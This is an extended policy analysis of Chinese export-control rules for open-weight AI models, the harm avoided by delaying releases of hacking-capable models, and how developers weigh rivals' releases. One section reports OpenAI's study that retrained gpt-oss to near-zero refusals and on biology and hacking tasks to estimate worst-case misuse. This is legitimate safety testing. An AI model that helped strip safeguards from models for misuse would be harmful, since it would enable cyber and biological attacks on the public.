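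Cheung and Wang emphasize domestic security most. Chinese ministries, banks and military units that hold the weights can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants models it can install on its own machines, but not why developers also post the weights on Hugging Face, since they could deliver them privately to Chinese institutions. The diplomatic and commercial reasons matter more for worldwide publication.

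### An unsettled position

Xi Jinping addressed the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with some listeners' conclusion that this committed China to open weights whatever the risk. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and Xi immediately followed it with a demand for "security and controllability". He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy documents routinely pair development with security in this way. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

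He also thinks the government can stop a release whenever it chooses, by legal means or otherwise. If that is right, officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. One explanation, which a senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the hardware to run such models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which does have it, already has better models. That argument is less reassuring when applied to criminals, who can rent servers and do damage without threatening the state.

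Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to change officials' minds. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so a dissident with a good model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. Webster finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to Chinese interests would change their minds. Chinese models apparently did not yet pose such a threat in July, when the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at building exploits.

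Chinese scholars have meanwhile been working out what a middle course would look like. At a roundtable convened in May by the intellectual-property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Developers would file general-purpose open technology with the regulator.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls.
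- Technology central to national security would stay closed, or open only within a strictly controlled circle.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. The Ministry of Commerce had also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

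### The October draft

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. China has revised the list repeatedly since 2001. The Georgetown translation of MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a review. In practice, the exporter of a restricted technology needs a licence. Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American assets were sold.

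Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. These comprise six proposed prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibitions cover AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set benchmarks and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for use in those settings. The restrictions cover AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the most advanced large models.

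"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, interprets this entry mainly as protection for intellectual property and the cyber entries mainly as protection for the state. Two recent cases support this interpretation. Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore, and the draft would put similar deals under export control. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a state-media defence of the draft, complains that a Chinese AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. Much of the draft targets companies that leave China, a separate concern from misuse of published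 models.

### Which models the thresholds catch

A large model's core technology becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three tests. They catch very different sets of models.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | None. The largest are at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
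| Among the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Depends on the ranking and the date |

The model counts come from ChinaTalk, which relies on Epoch AI's estimates. The computing threshold, a number American regulators have also used, would need a fivefold increase over the largest Chinese training runs. It is a poor fit for Chinese models because most of them use a mixture-of-experts design, which keeps the computation low for a model's size. A common approximation for the operations needed in training is

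C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. A model that used all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would get there after about six trillion.

A threshold based on total parameters therefore covers more of the Chinese frontier than one based on compute, and it will soon cover even more. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no model above two trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed that number, and Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they can stay below the threshold, and a model with 1.9 trillion parameters might be just as capable.

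The ranking test closes that gap but is less certain, because the ministries name no ranking that would settle a dispute. It draws on evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, covering overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so it would have qualified on performance as well as size. A weaker model could qualify if many people use it.

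Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by an American law firm, specifies that the ranking applies at the time of export. A developer whose model is restricted only by its rank could therefore wait until newer models push that model out of the top ten, then publish it without a licence. The developer of a model over the size limit would have to wait for the ministries to change the list. The Ministry of Commerce has promised to remove outdated technologies promptly, according to a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

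### Is "important data" a further condition?

Reports disagree about whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on sensitive data. According to The Straits Times, which carried a Bloomberg report, the restriction covers models that were trained on "important data" and have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is a legal category in China, which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If that report is right, Moonshot could stay outside the rule by keeping such data out of its training set.

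Both law firms instead read important data as a separate ground for control. Akin lists models trained on important data and models over the thresholds as separate targets. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the annex to the announcement, describes two exceptions that apply only to the entry on important data. One applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and has not substantially improved core research in the field, the developer has taken security precautions, and the model does not reproduce the data. The other applies when the data is lawfully public. The firm warns that neither exception exempts a model from the other controls on core technology. That warning would make little sense if those controls covered only models trained on important data.

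The ministry's published answers do not mention important data, so they don't resolve the disagreement. The reading that treats model size and important data as separate criteria is better supported, and it widens the draft's scope in two ways. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold whatever Moonshot trained it on, and a small, unremarkable model could need a licence because of its training data.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

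China's Ministry of Commerce treats a new open release of restricted technology as an export and proposes to make permission nearly automatic. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that a ministry spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the "technology exports" that would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. A company could in effect export as soon as it declared the export. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

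The two provisions apply at different moments. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone can keep copying them. Moonshot would need the automatic licence to release a successor of the same size, because that model's weights would not yet be public. Sending K3's unpublished training code abroad could also still require a licence, even though the weights are public.

Automatic licensing is available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a prohibited tool for generating malicious code or a model trained on core data. For other models, the rules would be easiest on developers who keep the weights entirely to themselves or publish them openly. Foreigners who use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website receive no technology under the ministry's test, so the developer needs no export licence. Installing the model on the developer's own cloud servers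 abroad counts as an export but can qualify for an automatic licence. Publishing the weights openly would also qualify for one, but giving them to a single foreign customer may require an ordinary licence.

That ordering suits a government that wants to protect intellectual property while keeping the benefits of open source. It makes little sense as a defence against misuse, because a private customer is easier to vet than everyone on the internet. The statement accompanying the draft refers to malicious actors, and the cyber prohibitions may well address them. But for general-purpose models, the proposal applies one of the lightest procedures to the most widely accessible form of release.

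Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way on that date. Companies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Open release is not among the named cases, but ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

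Companies seem to have taken it that way. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and gone ahead with open-sourcing and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Yuyuan Tantian speaks for a state broadcaster that had good reason to calm foreign users, and two companies are a small sample. Still, the announcement fits the ministry's promise that releases would continue, and it shows that at least two developers notified the government when releasing their models.

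### After the comments closed

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also treats it as a proposal, though the law firm may have written it before the deadline. The registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, so if the decision is slow, Beijing gets advance notice of exports but no new licensing rule. China's economic planning agency also said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

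Weights published before the draft rule takes effect will count as public technology, which gives developers a reason to publish early. ChinaTalk suggests that companies may do so with models above the thresholds. A burst of large Chinese open models over the winter would therefore be weak evidence of how many will follow.

With the proposal, Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow but "is making clear that it can", according to the standfirst of Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. Once open release depends on a licence, officials could restrict it with a small change, such as tightening the conditions for an automatic licence, making developers pass a security review first, or moving a category from restricted to prohibited. They could also keep some foreign users supplied, since the ministry has promised extra help with technology exports between WAICO members.

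Chinese controls would affect the next generation of models but would not recall those already on the internet. Future releases would also be affected if Moonshot or Z.ai followed Alibaba and sold access to its best model instead of publishing the weights. An American rule that looks futile today because people can download Kimi K3 may work better against a later capability that no Chinese developer has released. But Washington cannot count on Chinese developers to withhold that capability, because Beijing can keep the licences automatic for as long as openness serves China's interests.

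## What restriction still buys when a rival releases months later

Suppose an American company withholds a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent some months later. Attackers went without the capability for those months, and defenders with early access could spend the time fixing their systems. The futility argument is that the restriction failed because anyone can now download the capability, but this leaves out the benefit of the delay. How much harm the delay prevents depends on how fast defences improve compared with how fast the rival catches up.

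### The value of a delay

A simple model makes the comparison explicit. Let L be the number of months between the closed model's appearance and the rival's open release. Defenders start hardening their systems as soon as the closed model appears. If attackers had free use of the model on that first day, they would do expected harm at a rate of h<sub>0</sub> per month. Hardening halves this rate every T months, so after t months it is

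h(t) = h<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>−t/T</sup>.

If the developer publishes the weights at once, attackers can use them from the start. The total expected harm is the area under the curve:

H = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> h(t) dt = h<sub>0</sub>T / ln 2.

If the developer withholds the weights, the harm begins in month L, when the rate has already fallen to h<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>−L/T</sup>. From there the curve has the same shape as before but starts lower, so the remaining harm is H · 2<sup>−L/T</sup>. The share of the total harm that the restriction avoids is therefore

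1 − 2<sup>−L/T</sup>.

The table shows this calculation for lags of four and seven months, the ends of the range UK AISI measured for cyber skills. The values of T are illustrative because nobody has measured T.

| T (months) | L (months) | Share of total harm avoided | Harm avoided, in months at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 55% | 4.8 |
| 60 | 4 | about 5% | 3.9 |
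| 60 | 7 | about 8% | 6.7 |

The last column shows that the delay avoids slightly more harm in absolute terms when defences improve slowly. A restriction always avoids the harm that attackers would have done during the window, and slow hardening keeps that harm high throughout. The share avoided is low only because so much harm follows the window. With T at 60 months, at least 92% of the harm still happens, which makes the futility argument look strong. The absolute amount matters when deciding whether to restrict, while the share helps in judging whether restriction is enough.

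### Why cyber and biology may differ

Cyber defence may resemble the six-month case because a vendor can send a software fix to millions of machines, and the model that found the flaw can often help write the fix. Biological defences include vaccines, treatments, protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks, which require factories, trials and public money. Five years is a plausible guess for much of that work.

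This contrast has exceptions, because T depends on the kind of attack and the defences against it, and a whole field will include both short and long values. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could start screening orders fairly quickly if a law required it, while a hospital may run an old scanner for a decade without updating its software.

The model also assumes that the harm rate keeps halving until almost nothing is left, but some systems never get fixed. If a quarter of the initial harm rate is permanent and the rest halves every six months, a four-month delay avoids 28% of the harm over two years, compared with 39% if everything eventually gets fixed.

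A third assumption is that attackers have no access before the rival's release. By July 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack, according to The Decoder. If attackers get around the safeguards on the public versions, some of the harm happens before the rival's release, and the delay prevents less of it.

### Adaptation buffers

The idea of using a rival's lag to prepare predates the models that made it urgent. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm a given capability causes once it has spread.

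The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer" (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, 2025). She describes it as a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models of the day, which always need enormous computing clusters, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to build them. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming laptop only a couple of years later.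 Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fixed-capability problem, so governments that tried to deny access permanently would have to monitor a growing number of people and would achieve less over time.

She still sees value in restriction and supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited, targeted restriction that delays wide availability, and she counts the existing lag between closed and open models as valuable friction. The other is better forecasting, so that preparation can begin earlier.

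The formula shows how closely these two are related. If tests give warning and defenders start F months before the closed model appears, the harm that remains after the rival's release is

(h<sub>0</sub>T / ln 2) · 2<sup>−(F + L)/T</sup>.

F and L affect the remaining harm only through their sum, so a month of warning has the same effect on it as a month of delay. A rival cannot take away the warning by releasing its own model. This matters most in biology. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer period for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

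She acknowledges that the plan could fail if several threats arrive at once, if critical infrastructure is too hard to overhaul in time, or if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would end the window early even without a new release. She does not extend the argument to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, where society has no comparable experience of adapting.

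### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in 2026 through staged access, in which selected users get a capable model before everyone else. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans and similar skills would soon spread. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access for defensive work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

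The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

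Access then widened in steps. In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it described how business customers of its Claude Security product can have the successor model scan code they own (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes without direct access to the model, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. In October, the company merged its schemes into a programme with three tiers (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The US government helps vet the members of the least restricted tier.

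By then, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches had been released. If each patch fixes one flaw, the patches cover about 7% of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic's own scans had found. Anthropic thinks the true number of vulnerabilities is at least five times higher, but it is extrapolating from a small survey about its own product.

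The buffer has lasted longer than the measured lag suggested it would. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted UK AISI's Andrew Strait as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Late in the year, people were still waiting for a Chinese equivalent, which makes L about eight months so far. If T is six months, a lag of eight months would avoid 60% of the harm. We can judge whether that value of T is realistic by looking at what defenders achieved in those eight months.

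### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a patch and installed it on the machines at risk. Anthropic said in May that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies working on their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

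The backlog in open-source software grew over the summer. On 2 November, a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Outside security firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, judges the same project a failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes because it relies on entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which does not yet include many of the findings. The dashboard's 629 is the better total. VulnCheck makes a stronger case by comparing the figures over time. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings while the ledger gained 15 fixes, and duplicates rose from two to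 more than 1,600. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. That fits poorly with a 94% accuracy rate, although one project is a small sample.

Installation takes longer still. Verizon's annual breach report, as summarised by CyberScoop, put the median time to patch a vulnerability fully at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, so they predate Mythos Preview. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

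The medians of six weeks to three months cover only the last stage, after someone has identified the flaw, and we can learn little from them about systems that owners never patch. They therefore don't show that T = 6 is pessimistic. A Linux flaw from the autumn shows how the stages add up. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and Claude wrote an attack that took full control of certain servers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, yet on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. One researcher's scans found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature, and someone was already scanning for the bug.

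Another result in the same column suggests that many flaws remain. In mid-October, more than six months after Glasswing began, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel, at about $1,279 each. Each attack gives an ordinary user account full control of the machine. If an open model could do the same, a moderately funded criminal group could afford it. T was therefore probably longer than six months for open-source infrastructure in 2026, though it may be shorter for a company like Mozilla, which finds and fixes flaws in its own code and ships the updates itself.

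Counts of unpatched flaws overstate the danger, though, because attackers use very few of them. Google's threat researchers observed attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck had seen attackers use two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Defenders can't fully tell which flaws attackers will use, but if they could, they would reduce harm much faster than the patch totals imply. The flaws that AI finds are also more serious than average, since half of those in Google's data let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest.

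Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Google recorded one group exploiting an AI-discovered flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers similar findings by the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck found a longer median of 80 days from disclosure to the first confirmed attack, but *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) notes that this was down from 120 days a year earlier. A burst of discoveries in the months before a rival's release can therefore leave organizations that patch slowly worse off for a while.

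### If defenders waste the window

The formula assumes that hardening starts when the closed model appears, but the backlog gives reason to doubt this. If organisations do nothing until an open equivalent is out, the whole curve moves L months to the right, and the restriction postpones the harm without reducing it.

Some organisations clearly started early, and others did not. If half of the expected harm falls on organisations that wait, the restriction avoids half the share in the table. That is a fair reason to spend more on helping organisations use the delay. Anthropic's August fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security addresses the right bottleneck, although credits pay for computing and maintainers mostly need more people. A government that expects no such spending should not claim the full benefit of a delay.

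Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it was attacked in July. UK AISI points out that no provider can change or withdraw an open model already in use. Staged access reaches comparatively few organisations. Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools.

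Suppose this slows hardening to half its usual pace during the window, so that the harm rate halves every 12 months instead of every six, and defenders return to the faster pace once everyone has the model. The share of harm avoided then falls from 37% to 21% for a four-month lag, and from 55% to 33% for a seven-month lag. Some benefit remains because attackers also lack the model. Early fixes to shared software reach organisations that never had access. Where the bottleneck is an overworked maintainer, giving a thousand more people a bug-finding model may mostly add bug reports rather than fixes.

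The formula still leaves out a real loss raised in the objection. Excluded defenders face ordinary attacks from people using existing tools, and a better model would have helped against those too.

### Whether the rival's lag depends on American policy

So far L has been a fixed number set by the rival. If Chinese developers learn from American models, American restraint can make L longer. With T = 6, lengthening L from four months to seven would raise the share avoided from 37% to 55%.

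The main evidence concerns distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. If he is right, and if Anthropic's filters explain K3's weakness at building exploits, as The Decoder suggests, then withholding a skill slowed its spread. But Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains, and the explanation fits GLM-5.2 less well. Opus 4.8 was also still among Anthropic's latest public models on 2 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have shaped the last stages of K3's training but hardly the whole model. Restricting access plausibly lengthens the lag in the restricted skill, but we can't tell from this evidence by how many months.

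Restrictions on other channels would have different effects. Chinese models held almost all the top places among open models by late 2025, so a rule against publishing American weights would remove little that Chinese developers need. Published research is probably more useful to them, but holding it back would also slow American universities and companies. Developers also can't easily hide that a capability exists. Anthropic announced in April that a model could find decades-old flaws on its own, which helps every competitor decide what to train for. The limits on overseas computing affect L more directly, since they can delay a Chinese model whether or not its makers copied anything.

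L also depends on other American companies. If a second American developer published an equivalent model or sold one without effective safeguards, the window would close before any Chinese release.

### Weighing the delay against its costs

A restriction is worthwhile if the harm it avoids during the window exceeds its cost over the same months. The hardest quantity to estimate is the initial harm rate. In its launch announcement, Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide. If free release of a Mythos-class model at first added 1% to that, an illustrative figure, the harm would start at about $420 million a month, and a four-month delay with T = 6 would avoid about $1.3 billion. If it added 0.01%, the delay would avoid about $13 million, much less than the credits Anthropic committed. Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends more on marginal risk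 than on the length of the lag.

The drawbacks of restriction depend on its form. Staged access to one model prevents excluded customers from using it, though a developer can reduce that loss by selling a filtered version. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which blocks hacking work that could be used for attack as well as defence. In June, a blunter US export-control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for defenders. A ban on publishing weights affects startups and researchers with no connection to the dangerous use.

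Restrictions get harder to enforce the longer they have to last. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, point to nuclear nonproliferation, which has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equally durable bottleneck. This is a strong argument against trying to deny a capability permanently, but a much weaker one against a developer withholding one model for six months.

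The benefit of each additional month also falls. With T = 6, the first month of delay avoids about 11% of the total harm and the seventh avoids between 5% and 6%, while excluded users lose roughly the same amount every month. That favours starting with strict limits and steadily widening access, which is broadly what Anthropic did between April and October. Once a Chinese company publishes a model that is equally good at the dangerous task, a rule against publishing the same capability in America prevents almost no further misuse but keeps all its drawbacks. It would therefore be sensible to decide in advance when the rule lapses.

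## How developers use rivals' open models to justify their own releases

American developers also compare their models with Chinese ones when they decide whether to publish weights. If people can already download a Chinese model with similar abilities, a company can argue that releasing its own adds little harm. The argument is often right about a single release, but it works less well as a standing policy because each new model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

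### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the standard version of this reasoning. Earlier studies had often shown that an open model could do something alarming without checking what people could do already. A language model might give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models or older technologies, such as web search. They break the assessment into six steps:

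1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out which defences exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six might still be right about the danger, but they don't establish on their own that open models had increased it.

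In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Fake sexual images of real people posed a considerable marginal risk in their view, because users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. By 2026, AI models were finding flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them, so a developer can't simply reuse the 2024 judgement about software flaws.

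The result also depends on the baseline. Steps 2 and 3 use a world without open models, so they assess what open models as a group have added. A company usually asks what its own model would add to a world that already contains everyone else's. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, so this is a legitimate use of their framework, but the question is narrower and will usually produce a smaller estimate. They also warn that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no method for weighing risks against benefits or against the downsides of not releasing, it misses dangers nobody has thought of, and it does not make developers coordinate.

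### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They worked at OpenAI and had access to its training methods.

Developers had typically reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. Because attackers can retrain a model to stop refusing, the OpenAI team did the same, bringing the refusal rate close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained the model further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did not release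 the modified models.

In biology, the team compared gpt-oss with three open models, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did against them.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
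| Long written answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the others |
| Four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the team's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The team tested the original gpt-oss without browsing to make the fairest comparison with the Chinese models. On most tests, at least one Chinese model scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

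The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with the Chinese models. The extra training improved gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Many of the failures came from managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

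OpenAI therefore had two arguments for release. The absolute argument was that even the retrained model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The relative argument was that gpt-oss added little to what the Chinese models already offered. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and say their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

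The relative argument is somewhat conservative, because OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with Chinese models that nobody had retrained. An attacker could improve those models too, so the true difference was probably smaller than the table shows. But the training dataset was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only measure of marginal risk, although one model may be easier to run or retrain than another with the same score. The absolute argument is easier to check because it does not depend on how well anyone tested a rival's model. But the biology tests used a version of o3 that had no refusals and was not available to the public. Scoring below it shows that gpt-oss was under OpenAI's limit, but does not show that attackers already had an equally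 capable model.

### What company policies allow

Several American companies' safety policies take rivals' releases into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

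Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The requirement to stay more protective limits a race to the bottom among companies that sell access to their models, since OpenAI can run better filters than a competitor. The requirement is hard to apply to open weights because users can remove the safeguards from either company's model. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but the gpt-oss study suggests that modest reductions have little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did roughly as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

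Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI has to make an announcement only when it formally lowers its standards, so a rival's release could influence a decision without public notice.

OpenAI also limits which dangers it tracks. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it in the same way, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. OpenAI credits Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework with helping to inspire its criteria. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and called it more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons,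 cyberattacks and loss of control.

OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 version of its policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the policy's critical thresholds.

Anthropic keeps its best models closed, so it would use the comparison with rivals' models to justify training or selling a model. It used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

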